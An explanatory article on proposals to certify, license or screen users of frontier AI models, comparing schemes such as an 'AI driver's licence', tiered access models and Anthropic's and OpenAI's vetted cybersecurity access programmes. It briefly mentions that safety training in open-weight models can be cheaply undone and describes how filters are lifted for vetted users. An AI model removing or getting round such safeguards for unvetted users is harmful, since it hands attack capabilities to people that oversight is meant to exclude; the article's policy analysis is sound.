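# Certification and training requirements for users of the most powerful generative AI models

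## What is a certification requirement for AI users?

A certification requirement for AI users is a rule that people must complete a course or pass a test before they may use the most capable AI models. Some versions add a registry of certificate holders that AI companies or regulators can consult. People usually compare the requirement to driver licensing, in which a learner studies, passes a test and goes onto a list that the police can check. Few such rules exist for AI so far, and people who discuss them tend to use "licence", "certificate" and "verification" interchangeably.

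The rule would apply to frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) defines them partly by danger, as highly capable models that could severely threaten public safety, for instance by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. The definition uses the word "could" because a company has to plan a release before anyone knows everything the model can do. It excludes narrow systems, such as one that only designs toxic compounds. *Frontier AI Regulation* concedes that the definition is too imprecise for a regulation.

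A certification rule for users has to specify which models it covers, and a fixed threshold soon becomes outdated. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, July 2023) proposed a threshold slightly above the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Three years later, that threshold would cover many models that people use for routine office work.

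### How people reach a model, and where a provider can refuse

Suppose a hospital asks someone to do penetration testing, which means breaking into its computer network as a criminal would, but with permission, so that the hospital can fix the weaknesses. The tester wants to use a frontier model to look for these weaknesses and write the code that exploits them.

The tester can get that help in three main ways. They can type the request into a chat product such as ChatGPT or Claude, connect their own software to the model through a programming interface (API), or download an open-weight model, whose files anyone can copy, and run it on their own machine. The first two routes pass through a provider, the company that offers access and can see and refuse requests. Sometimes another firm operates between the provider and the user, because cloud companies resell models and software companies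 build them into products. The provider may then know the firm without knowing who is typing.

A provider can restrict access at several points. It can refuse to open an account. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company sometimes asks ordinary users for government-issued ID and makes no exceptions. A provider can also open the account but reserve some capabilities for approved customers, or it can stop a single request. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. If they flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions in the company's early data. Finally, the provider can close the account afterwards.

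The only real chance to control who uses a model with downloadable weights comes before the weights are published. A former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates the US airwaves, illustrated this with pirate radio in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024). Broadcasting without a licence is easy, and one station that the commission shut down was a laptop feeding a cheap transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. If anything, the comparison understates the regulator's difficulty, because the commission can trace a pirate station's signal using vehicles with direction finders. A model running on a private computer gives off no such signal, so a certificate that only providers check does not restrict the person running it.

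### Why the question became practical in 2026

Until 2026, user certification was largely hypothetical, because AI companies generally sold the same model to everyone who paid. In April of that year, Anthropic decided against a general release of its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its large jump in capability. About 40 organisations got access, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). The same month, OpenAI offered its security tools more widely, but required stronger proof of identity and trustworthiness for access to stronger tools.

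Anthropic put a model of that class on general sale less than three months later, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. It released the model as two products. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with its safeguards on, and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of vetted organisations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement, with Fable 5.2 available to all users and Mythos 5.2 available to organisations that apply through a verification programme.

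The split exists because some capabilities are dual-use, meaning they serve both protective and harmful work. The tester's request for a way into the hospital's network could match an extortionist's word for word. No filter can distinguish the two from the text alone, so the provider has to learn something about the sender.

### Four checks on a user

Identity verification establishes that users are who they say they are. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* asks for a physical government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and the company uses the result only to confirm who someone is. The hospital's tester passes if the passport is genuine and the face matches. A thief with a genuine passport passes too. OpenAI accordingly warns individual applicants to its security programme that completing the identity step does not guarantee approval. (Banks have a wider duty, "know your customer",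 which also covers what the customer is likely to do with the account.)

Screening assesses whether an applicant's record, employer or purpose makes misuse likely. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an organisation with its own testing team has to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A small outside firm without an industry accreditation has to show, among other things, that it registered as a business at least a year ago and has recently done this kind of work. Because screening is a prediction, it can reject an honest firm that is too new to meet the one-year rule or accept an established firm that employs someone dishonest.

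Certification proves that a user has certain knowledge because they have completed set training or passed a test. For the hospital job, Anthropic accepts established qualifications in offensive security, such as OSCP, GPEN and CREST Registered Tester. An in-house team can offer published work or a redacted test report instead, but the small firm without an accreditation must have at least two certified testers. The rule for the small firm is a full certification requirement, though a narrow one, because the exams are about hacking. Passing shows that a tester can attack a network, but not that they know what to do when an AI model strays beyond the agreed target or reports a hole that isn't there. Anthropic lists no course on these problems among its conditions. Proposals for general user certification, such as *The AI Driver's Licence*, aim to ensure that users have this second kind of knowledge.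 Neither kind shows what a user intends, since a criminal can also pass the exam and may become better at crime by studying for it.

A user licence is legal permission to use a model, which the granting authority can withdraw. It may depend on certification, screening or both. The Brookings essay calls a licence an act of exclusion, because those without one may not take part, and adds that it also places duties on the holder. The essay's early example is an English law of 1552 that required alehouse keepers to obtain licences, in order to control disorder among their customers.

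Company approval already works somewhat like this. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion when it sees activity that breaks its policies. But this permission is private, so a tester who loses it at one company can apply to another that may not know about the first decision. The loss of a legal licence would apply at every provider bound by the same law.

Certification requirements also differ in who holds the permission. Anthropic and OpenAI open their penetration-testing tiers only to organisations, which then decide which employees get access. A freelance tester cannot apply alone, whatever certificates they have. Most proposals are for certifying individuals, so evidence from company programmes applies to those proposals only in part.

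### Licensing users and licensing developers

In most debates since 2023, "AI licensing" has meant licensing the companies that build models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Congress that year for an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". Anderljung and colleagues discussed licences for releasing frontier models and perhaps for developing them.

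The same is true of the plans that drew attention in 2026, none of which would require the hospital's tester to hold a certificate. In July, the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator that would examine the safety of models with input from the industry, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The idea draws on Finra, which oversees American brokerage firms and also examines and registers individual brokers, but the plan took up only the vetting of products. In November, Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, described a bill under which AI laboratories would need credentials from a new federal department, with prison terms of up to 20 years for the worst offenders. The bill would pause advanced development until a regulator has rules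 and model reviews in place, according to its sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar).

The Brookings essay separates two worries behind these licences: that people will lose control of AI systems, and that society will lose control of what people do with them. A developer licence can address both to some extent, since a regulator can demand safeguards against misuse before release. A user licence mainly addresses the second, because a training course might help a user notice a model behaving badly but doesn't change the model.

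The essay's case against licensing developers applies only partly to users. Its author had overseen more than three million radio licences and concluded that the licences enriched the companies lucky enough to hold them. That objection is strongest when permits are scarce. A certificate that anyone can earn in a few days is not scarce in the same way, although professionals who hold one may still gain from keeping others out. The objection about freely downloadable models applies fully to users.

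### A registry of users and a registry of models

The term "AI registry" has the same ambiguity. Hadfield and colleagues proposed that developers file confidential descriptions of their large models with the government, covering size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. Users' only duty would be to avoid unregistered models. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) develops the plan in detail. It adds the computing power used in training, security measures and test results to what developers would file, and states that such a registry should impose no licensing requirements.

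A tester looks up a model in a model registry before using it, while a provider would look up the tester in a registry of certified users. The user registry would also have far more entries, and they would contain personal data: names, certificates, expiry dates and perhaps past suspensions.

Rules for organisations and checks on individuals can exist side by side. McKernon and colleagues describe the US Federal Select Agent Program, which covers dangerous pathogens and toxins. Organisations that handle them must register, state which agents they hold and disclose who has access, and the government runs background checks on key individuals. The programme deals with physical material in a limited number of laboratories, which is much easier to count than people with an internet connection.

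### Three jobs for a user scheme

Supporters of certification hope for up to three results. A scheme can achieve one without the others, and each needs its own kind of evidence, so evaluators have to test them separately.

One aim of a certification requirement is competence, meaning fewer accidents and errors of judgement. A well-meaning tester might let an AI model probe a hospital's network unsupervised and knock out a system that the wards depend on. To find out whether training prevents such mistakes, researchers would compare trained and untrained people on real tasks and count their errors. A high mark in the final exam is weaker evidence, because people can know a rule and still ignore it under pressure.

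Another aim is exclusion, which means fewer dangerous users. The worry is someone who poses as the hospital's tester, or a real tester who plans to sell what they find. A course does little to stop either, so the scheme has to rely mostly on screening. The evidence has to cover how many such people a scheme turns away and what they do next. If an attacker moves to an open-weight model or borrows a certified colleague's account, the scheme has inconvenienced honest users without making the hospital safer.

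The last is traceability, which means that if someone misuses a model, investigators can connect the act to a person. This requires a verified identity, a log of what the account did, and some assurance that the account's owner was the one using it, but no exam. A registry supplies at most the verified identity. Providers keep the logs, often only briefly. Anthropic keeps the traffic on its most capable models for 30 days in almost all cases. A hospital that discovers a break-in six weeks later might find the tester's name in the registry but no record of what the tester asked the model to do. Evidence that a registry improves traceability would have to come from actual investigations in which a name on file led police to a culprit they could not have found as quickly without it.

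## What schemes have been proposed?

In May 2023, Microsoft made an early call for checks on AI users. It urged governments to license highly capable models and to adapt the rule that banks must know their customers. Under its version, called KY3C, developers would have to know which cloud their model runs on, companies selling access would have to know who their customers are, and the public should be able to recognise AI-generated content. The proposal did not require customers to complete training or pass an exam.

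Proposals to teach users have mostly come from outside industry and government. The most complete is the AI driver's licence, which Joshua W posted in 2024 on LessWrong, a discussion site where many people write about the risks of advanced AI. Fellow participants in an AI safety course commented on the draft, and the post describes the scheme as a sketch that still needs a feasibility study.

### The AI driver's licence

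Under the proposal, a person would need a licence to use an "advanced" AI system, and the company offering the system would have to check for it. Either could face penalties for breaking the rule. The proposal adds no duties for developers, because most other plans already focus on them.

Three kinds of organisation would administer the scheme. An international body, such as the standards organisation ISO, would set the requirements and keep them up to date. Independent organisations would run the exam and issue the licences. Governments would write the requirement into law, audit the issuers and check that providers turn unlicensed users away. The proposal calls for a single standard on the grounds that governments working separately would duplicate effort and end up with different rules. It cites the precedent of ISO 13485, a standard for makers of medical devices, which Australia, Japan,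 the UK and others have written into their own law.

Independent issuers would compete for customers, and the proposal predicts that the cheapest and most convenient licences would win. It treats this as an advantage because licences would spread quickly, but competition would also reward issuers for making their exams easy. Government audits would have to counteract that incentive, and the proposal leaves the penalty for improperly issuing a licence for later.

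The course and exam would be online and take an estimated five to twelve hours in total, though this is a rough figure because nobody has written the syllabus yet. Applicants could have their licence as soon as they had passed and proved their identity. One licence would cover every advanced system, on the grounds that types of AI model come and go too fast for separate classes like those for cars and lorries.

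The licence would be permanent by default, though the proposal leaves open the possibility of an expiry date, which new capabilities might justify. The case for one looks strong, because someone who passed in 2024, when the proposal listed GPT-4o as the state of the art, would have learned about chatbots but could now deploy an autonomous agent on a hospital's network without further training.

Before settling on this design, the authors compared four existing permissions:

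- **Hugging Face's terms of service.** Hugging Face is a site where people share models and datasets. Anyone over 13 can accept its terms, which takes about 42 minutes for those who read them and one minute for those who don't.
- **A CITI research certificate.** CITI runs online courses in research ethics. Its course on research with human data takes about five hours, ends in a test and produces a certificate that lasts five years. PhysioNet, a medical archive at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shares patient data only with researchers who have passed it.
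- **A British driving licence.** Learners need three to six months and about $2,000. They take a theory test and a practical test and have their eyesight checked.
- **A Swiss firearm licence.** This costs about $56 and takes weeks or months. The police check the applicant's criminal record and look for signs of a threat, but the applicant needs no safety training.

Despite its name, the AI driver's licence most resembles the CITI certificate. Both require an online course and exam from a non-government issuer, and people without the certificate are denied access. The AI licence has no equivalent of the practical driving test, in which an examiner watches the learner drive in traffic. It is also easier to get around than PhysioNet's requirement, because researchers usually can't get the same patient records elsewhere, whereas a user turned away by one AI provider can often try another.

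The Swiss licence is the only one of the four that screens applicants for dangerousness. The authors cite American evidence that links background checks to a 15% drop in homicides, and they agree that similar arguments apply to AI. They still leave the checks out, because these would make the licence slower, more expensive and less popular. They also quote research on gun laws which found that controlling who may own a gun works better than controlling which guns people may own. They use this finding to defend having a single class of licence. But it supports screening at least as strongly, and without screening, anyone with valid identification who passes the exam gets in. That is a serious gap, since malicious use is one of the two risks the authors most want to reduce. (The other is organisational risk, meaning accidents that arise from human error and poor procedures.)

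The proposal mentions a registry only as a possible benefit. The scheme "could create" a list of people with access to advanced AI, which would help investigators after a breach. The proposal doesn't specify who would keep the list. With several competing issuers, providers would need either a shared list or a way to query every issuer.

The paper acknowledges other weaknesses. The licence would probably not address existential risk, because it does nothing to make the models themselves behave safely. Users could turn to providers abroad. If the rules become expensive or cumbersome, parts of the industry might move to a black market or to countries without such rules. The scheme might also strengthen existing monopolies.

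The only comment under the post rejects the idea. The commenter argues that every licence ultimately rests on the threat of force, and that even the old American restrictions on encryption applied only to exports. The commenter also expects a committee to fill the requirements with arbitrary rules that businesses would use against competitors, and objects to giving China and Russia a vote on what software people elsewhere may have. The argument about force would also count against licensing drivers. The warning about committees is harder to dismiss, because the proposal leaves the syllabus open and relies on an international body to write it well.

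### Which systems the licence would cover

The paper considers defining an "advanced" system by its abilities, for instance as AI that matches humans across a range of tasks. It instead uses the high-risk category of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, on the grounds that policymakers need something more tangible.

Whether AI falls into that category depends mainly on its use and hardly at all on its capability. The Act's list includes software that filters job applications, assesses people's creditworthiness or helps decide who receives public benefits. If the hospital's personnel department uses a simple program to rank applications for nursing posts, that program is high-risk, so the clerk who runs it would need an AI driver's licence. The penetration tester who asks a frontier model for code that breaks into the hospital's network would not need one, because security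 testing isn't on the list.

Legislators elsewhere treat these as different problems. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a background paper for a California hearing, describes automated decision systems as relatively simple tools that make predictions for a narrow purpose. It contrasts them with frontier models, which differ in what they can do and in how they can fail or be misused. The EU's law makes a similar distinction. Its table of contents, reprinted in *Safety Compliance* (2025), lists a separate chapter on general-purpose models, with six articles ranging from the classification of models with "systemic risk" to codes of practice.

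A general-purpose model can fall into the high-risk category if a company builds it into a hiring product. People who use that product would then need the licence, but anyone could use the same model in an ordinary chat window without it.

The choice of category also undermines the licence's expected incentive for companies to build less dangerous models, which people could use without a licence. A company can't take its hiring program off the high-risk list by making it less capable, only by selling it for some other purpose.

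A simple fix would be to tie the licence to the Act's systemic-risk class instead. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model is in this class if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The change would cover the tester's model and leave out the clerk's program. It would also cover everyone who asks a frontier model for help with a letter, so far more people would need to take the course. The proposal lists its scope among the points to re-examine, and changing the scope would alter the proposal more than changing any other point.

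### What a licence holder should know

The AI driver's licence proposal describes institutions but not what users would have to learn. Psychology Today's *Do We Need a Driver's License to Use AI?* comes closer to a syllabus, proposing a "digital driver's license" that requires "double literacy". Human literacy covers critical thinking, ethical reasoning, and awareness of bias, power and one's own mental limits. Algorithmic literacy covers how AI works. Holders should know that training data can carry biases, that pattern recognition has limits, and that models hallucinate, or state falsehoods as facts.

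An examiner could test algorithmic literacy with questions that have right answers, but human literacy is much harder to examine. A candidate could correctly define overconfidence on a multiple-choice paper without being able to notice it in themselves. Walther's *When AI Thinks for You, Your Brain Pays the Price* also recommends double literacy to managers, where it is meant to prevent "cognitive debt", the hidden harm of letting a machine do one's thinking. That is a sensible aim for a workplace course, but a regulator would struggle to set a pass mark for it.

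The essay also gets its history wrong. It says that 49,000 Americans died in car accidents in 1966 and that the country responded by requiring driver's licences, but every state already licensed drivers by then. The new federal law of 1966 set safety standards for vehicles. If anything, the episode supports rules for the companies that build AI, because licences had not prevented those deaths.

Cyberwise's *AI Driver's Ed* also compares using AI to driving, but it opposes restrictions. It offers teenagers eight rules of the road instead, on the ground that "restrictions don't teach judgment". This is a fair objection to a ban. It has less force against a licence if the required course teaches judgment, because a licence restricts access only until the person has taken the course.

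*Autonomous License Compact*, one person's proposal on the software site GitHub, concerns AI agents, which can spend money, run code and start further agents without waiting for approval. It warns that in most countries the person who starts an agent may be legally responsible for everything the agent does, and that many users don't realise this. It proposes a licence and compulsory insurance. An insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to keep asking how its customers supervise their agents, long after those customers have passed a one-off exam.

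### Access by tiers

In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, written for the SAFE AI Foundation USA, Toh and Jain (2026) first ask how dangerous a system could be and then decide who should have access to it. They sort systems into three tiers.

The first tier, "AI for Learning", is for students, teachers and the curious public. Its models are deliberately limited, and anyone can download them or use them anonymously. The second, "AI for Exploration", is for researchers, developers and businesses. At its lower end, people might still download models under a licence that restricts how they use them. At its upper end, users may have to register, prove their identity, accept a use policy and let the provider monitor what they do.

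The third tier contains frontier models. Only vetted organisations with a legitimate need would get access, under agreements that let the operator record their use and cut them off. Toh and Jain would not make the weights public, mainly because users who have them can cheaply undo a model's safety training. They cite researchers who did this to Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 in computing costs.

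None of MAIAM's tiers requires a course or a test. The first tier is meant to teach people about AI, including how to judge its output, but nothing they learn there counts towards admission to the second. MAIAM is therefore an identity verification and screening scheme. Its third tier excludes freelancers, as the companies' penetration-testing tiers do.

To place a system in a tier, Toh and Jain rate it on four scales. One is capability. Another is autonomy, which runs from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources, start further agents or change how it runs. The third scale is how much harm a failure could do in the field where people use the system. The last combines the system's declared purpose with the evidence that it is safe. Each scale suggests a tier, and the highest one wins:

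$$T = \max\{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S\}$$

Here $T_C$, $T_A$, $T_D$ and $T_S$ are the tiers suggested by capability, autonomy, field of use, and purpose and safety, respectively. For example, a security agent of moderate capability has $T_C = 2$. But if its maker sells it to run overnight without a human checkpoint, it reaches autonomy level 3, which puts it in tier 3, the top tier, whatever its other scores are.

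This rule closes the biggest gap in the AI driver's licence, because it puts a frontier model in the top tier even if nobody has declared a risky use for it. But Toh and Jain also put any system in tier 3 if it is offered for autonomous operation, or for operational use in fields such as aviation, financial markets and critical infrastructure. Read literally, that includes a modest program that schedules repairs at a power station. It also includes the coding agents that many programmers leave running for hours, which freelance programmers could no longer use.

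Toh and Jain give no numerical cut-offs. They would use training compute, the number of operations used in training, only as a minimum test, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount. Benchmark scores have problems too, since the questions may have been in the training data or models may already score near the maximum. They would base the boundary between the second and third tiers mainly on dangerous-capability evaluations, which test, for instance, how much a model helps someone trying to make a biological weapon. An independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, would decide, using criteria from an international standards organisation. This avoids a fixed threshold that goes out of date, but a business couldn't be sure in advance which tier its next tool would fall into.

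They also put the general principle into mathematical form. Let $X$ be the breadth of access to a system, from 0 for none to 1 for anonymous downloading by anyone. Then

$$X \leq B(C, A, D, S)$$

where $C$ stands for capability, $A$ for autonomy, $D$ for the stakes in the field of use and $S$ for purpose and safety. The limit $B$ never rises when capability, autonomy or the stakes increase, and it never falls when the evidence of safety improves. It reaches zero at a maximum capability, beyond which Toh and Jain think nobody should build or deploy a system at all.

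This formula's variables describe only the system, so trained and untrained applicants get the same result. The written rules for the third tier do cover an organisation's need and responsibility, but the formula omits both. A certification scheme would need another variable for the user's knowledge, along with evidence that more knowledge justifies wider access.

Toh and Jain concede that their scheme depends on institutions to run it and on evaluation methods that are still at an early stage. It would also concentrate capability in fewer hands. They expect the tiers to slow the spread of frontier models and make it more expensive, but not to stop it, because some weights will leak and some developers will publish theirs anyway.

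### Training as a condition of access

Only a legislature could make certification or training schemes for users binding on every provider in a country, and the licences in recent American proposals are not for users. The *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* comes closest to a rule about users. It would require developers to hold a licence to release a frontier model, and the type of licence would determine how widely they could share it. Users would not need a licence themselves, but the developer's licence could limit their access to a model. A low-risk model could be open to everyone.

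The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill of July 2026, concentrates on developers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk among the bill's requirements, which vary with the developer's size. The bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), creates a licence for the outside organisations that assess the largest developers, not for users. The bill to ban superintelligence would require permits for AI laboratories. Wilkins reports that it would also let the head of a new federal department keep adjusting the definition of "advanced" AI as the technology improves, an idea that a user scheme could borrow.

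In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Sharma (2025) proposes professional training and licensing for the engineers who build commercial AI products, rather than for users. Sharma argues that these engineers either don't know how to build better systems or have employers who tell them not to. A profession with its own technical and ethical standards could help with both problems. The argument applies only partly to users. An engineer's mistake can affect every customer of a product, so long training is easier to justify for a few thousand engineers than for millions of users.

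*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a report for the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, proposes making training a condition for users, though only for specialised software that makes predictions or designs in biology. It sorts these tools into four risk levels. Anyone may have a tool at the lowest level, such as one that predicts whether two proteins will interact. A tool at the highest level might have been trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and have new laboratory results confirming its predictions.

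The checks become stricter in steps. In the first step, the developer confirms the applicant's email address or phone number and looks for a link to an institution or group with a legitimate interest. In the second, it might hold a video call or inspect a government ID. It also looks for signs that the applicant belongs to the scientific community, such as publications, and checks that they have completed a training module. In the third step, it verifies a specific project, for example through grant documents or a colleague who knows the plans.

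The number of steps depends on the tool and on how the user gets access to it. Someone who wants to download a level 3 tool needs the first two steps, including the training. Someone who uses the same tool through the developer's own interface needs only the first, because the developer can watch for unusual requests and refuse them. Level 4 tools require the training either way. A frontier model provider could similarly ask little of people who use a closely monitored version and require a certificate from those who want fewer restrictions.

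The training requirement is tentative. Carter and Butchello qualify it with "if available" and describe all the checks as guidance that developers can adapt. The module would cover safeguarding biological AI tools against misuse. A researcher might learn from it not to give the model's files to a stranger, but still misread the model's predictions. The framework draws on six case studies, interviews with 15 more people and a workshop in September 2025, so it reflects what specialists consider workable, not the results of a trial.

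The framework also depends on conditions in biology that don't hold for general-purpose AI. Carter and Butchello model their checks on companies that make DNA to order, which already vet their customers. Most people with a good reason to use a virus-design tool work at an institution that can vouch for them. Users of a frontier model include shopkeepers, students and retired people, and requiring publications or a research affiliation would exclude nearly all of them. A short course is one of the few checks in the framework that they could realistically pass.

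The four most detailed proposals for checking users differ as follows.

| Proposal | Who is covered | What is tested | Who issues permission | Who keeps the register | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's KY3C (2023) | Customers of highly capable models | Nothing; the seller establishes who they are | Nobody; there is no certificate | Each seller, for its own customers | The duty falls on the seller |
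| AI driver's licence (2024) | Users of systems the EU classes as high-risk | Ethics and safe use, in an online exam | Independent organisations | Nobody named | No access without a licence; unspecified penalties for users, providers and issuers who break the rules |
| MAIAM (2026) | Users in the upper part of tier 2 and in tier 3 | No exam; identity in tier 2, the organisation and its purpose in tier 3 | Regulators set the conditions for access | No central keeper named; identity and use are on record | Loss of access |
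| Framework for biological AI tools (2026) | Users of tools above the lowest risk level, with lighter checks for monitored access | Legitimacy; completion of a training module for riskier access | The tool's developer or a hosting platform | Each developer or platform | Refused requests and follow-up questions |

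## What do AI companies already ask of users who want full access?

Anthropic and OpenAI offer the closest things to a user licence that people can apply for today. In these trusted-access programmes, which mainly cover computer security, the company vets a user and then lifts some of the restrictions that apply to everyone else. But Anthropic bans extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data at every level of access, and OpenAI warns approved customers that its safeguards may still block some requests.

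### Ordinary identity checks

Most people never apply to one of these programmes, and providers ask them at most to prove who they are. Developers who build software on OpenAI's models may have to verify their organisation. The common reasons OpenAI gives for failed verification are an expired or blurry document, a photo that doesn't match the selfie, a scan in place of the physical ID, and not meeting "current eligibility requirements". Apart from that last category, which is vague, none of the reasons concerns what the applicant wants to use the model for.

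Both companies give part of this work to Persona, an identity verification firm. Anthropic uses it to check the IDs and selfies of Claude users. OpenAI also uses it to check companies. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* explains that Persona may email an applicant's contact person to carry out a "Know Your Business" check, the corporate equivalent of a bank's customer check. OpenAI then decides itself whether the company is suitable. Passing Persona's check for one provider therefore doesn't earn a user approval from the other.

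### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program relaxes the company's filters for vetted users whose legitimate work may set them off, such as analysing malicious software or proving that an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anyone can ask Claude to review code, fix known flaws or sort through security alerts without joining the programme. Until October 2026, it had a single level of access and didn't include the Mythos models, Anthropic's most capable. Anthropic then added them and divided the programme into three tiers.

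Defense Access is for people who protect systems, for example by responding to break-ins or checking whether reported flaws are real. Individuals can apply, including volunteers who maintain open-source software and bug bounty hunters, whom companies pay for reporting flaws. Red Team Access covers attacks that a system's owner has authorised and the writing of exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. The hospital's penetration tester needs this tier. Specialized Access is for authorised attacks on systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and the networks that carry transfers between banks. An organisation can give Red Team Access to at most 75 people and Specialized Access to at most 25. Defense Access has no default limit.

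If the hospital employs its own testers, an administrator of its Claude account applies for the whole organisation, giving its legal name, address and registration number and describing the team's work. For Red Team Access, the hospital also has to name the team's head, give the team's approximate size, and prove that it takes security seriously. A current ISO 27001 security certificate or a paid bug bounty scheme that has run for at least a year would be enough. Anthropic wants evidence it can check independently, so a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

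If the hospital hires an outside firm instead, the firm must apply and get separate approval to work for customers. The firm's staff usually operate Claude themselves and give the hospital only finished work that they have reviewed. An established testing firm can support its application for Red Team Access with a single credential in its own name, such as a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. It doesn't need the certified testers that Anthropic requires of small firms without a credential, so certificates are one substitute for a reputation rather than a minimum standard for everyone.

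The security rules are stricter than the rules about skill. An account with weaker filters is worth stealing, so applicants for Defense Access must confirm that they use multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in. They must also replace their API keys, the passwords that software uses to reach the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, they will need a login method that a fake website can't capture, and long-lived keys will no longer be allowed. Red Team applicants must also use devices that their organisation controls, restrict outgoing network connections and carry out background checks. Anthropic asks the organisation to attest to all this and relies on its word.

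Once Anthropic has approved an organisation, the administrator can add people without a new application. In the upper tiers, the people added must belong to the team named in the original application. On Anthropic's Team plan, however, every user gets Defense Access, so if a small clinic gets approval for its one security specialist, its bookkeeper gets the same access. A certification scheme for individuals would have to examine both.

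Participants normally have to let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse. Organisations that already have an exemption from data retention for Anthropic's strongest models can keep it for internal work. For now, only organisations with an exemption can take part through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that resells access to AI models, because Bedrock doesn't yet support the human review of automated warnings that the programme requires by default.

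Specialized Access is the only tier in which a government helps to review every application. Applicants have to show that they are authorised to test the systems and list the tasks that Red Team Access doesn't allow. Anthropic then examines each organisation "in depth in collaboration with the US government", but doesn't specify whether officials only advise or can also block applications. If they can block applications, a foreign government could decide which tools a European grid operator may use to test its own network. Anthropic says it is working with the government to make more organisations eligible, including some outside the United States.

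In an earlier version of the October rules, Anthropic said it might refuse an organisation if it can't confirm who the applicant is, if the applicant's main business isn't defence against attacks, or if the applicant falls short of the requirements for its tier. Anthropic also considers whether local law could force an organisation to hand over its access, and it is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. A skilled and honest firm could be refused on either of these last two grounds, whatever its exam results. The current rules leave this list out, so new applicants know less about why they might be refused.

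A refused applicant can reapply after seven days and keep using the generally available models in the meantime. Anthropic can withdraw access from an organisation that serves customers without permission or breaks Anthropic's other rules. For the smaller offence of exceeding an upper tier's user limit, an organisation using Anthropic's developer console automatically loses access in all its workspaces until it is back under the limit.

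### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI began with a similar system of tiered access. Its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) set out three levels in May. Everyone could use GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards, vetted defenders could use the same model with fewer refusals, and a small group responsible for critical infrastructure could try GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI had trained that model mainly to be more permissive about security work and didn't expect it to be much more capable, so the extra vetting mostly gave customers a model that refused less.

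OpenAI illustrated the levels with a published flaw in React, software that many websites use. When a user asked for code that exploited the flaw, the standard GPT-5.5 refused and offered to write a scanner for vulnerable versions. With Trusted Access, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on. When the user then asked for a test against a live website, GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declined and suggested safer checks. GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack and used it to break into a practice machine.

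The user's last request named a website but didn't say who owned it or whether the owner had agreed to the test. At the top level, OpenAI therefore has to rely on its vetting of customers, their promise to stay within authorised work, and its own monitoring.

In August 2026, OpenAI replaced these levels with two tiers under a new name, Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes Daybreak Blue as the starting point for most defenders and Daybreak Red as the tier for advanced research and authorised attacks. OpenAI measured how often its models completed requests for advanced work, such as getting around a login or combining several flaws into one attack. The standard GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests, the same model under Daybreak Blue completed 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available only under Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%.

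Blue makes so little difference on this test because, at the launch, it removed only the separate filter that can block requests to GPT-5.6 Sol. The model could still refuse because of its training, whereas OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less. A defender who needs a working attack therefore gains almost nothing from Blue. The test covered only difficult, risky requests, so Blue may still help a lot with ordinary defensive work.

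The gap matters most for individuals, because they can apply only for Blue, though OpenAI says that a few may have Red as an exception. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, keep their standard safeguards unless the user has Red. An independent researcher can therefore pass every check that OpenAI offers to individuals and still get the same answers from GPT-6.2 Astra as a member of the public would.

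Those checks are fairly demanding. An individual must be at least 18, pay for a suitable plan and register a physical security key, a small device that proves the account's owner is present, before they can verify their identity. OpenAI then weighs the risks, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. If they later switch off the required account protection, they can lose their approval and have to verify their identity again. OpenAI's support staff can't overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. Daybreak also isn't available in every region.

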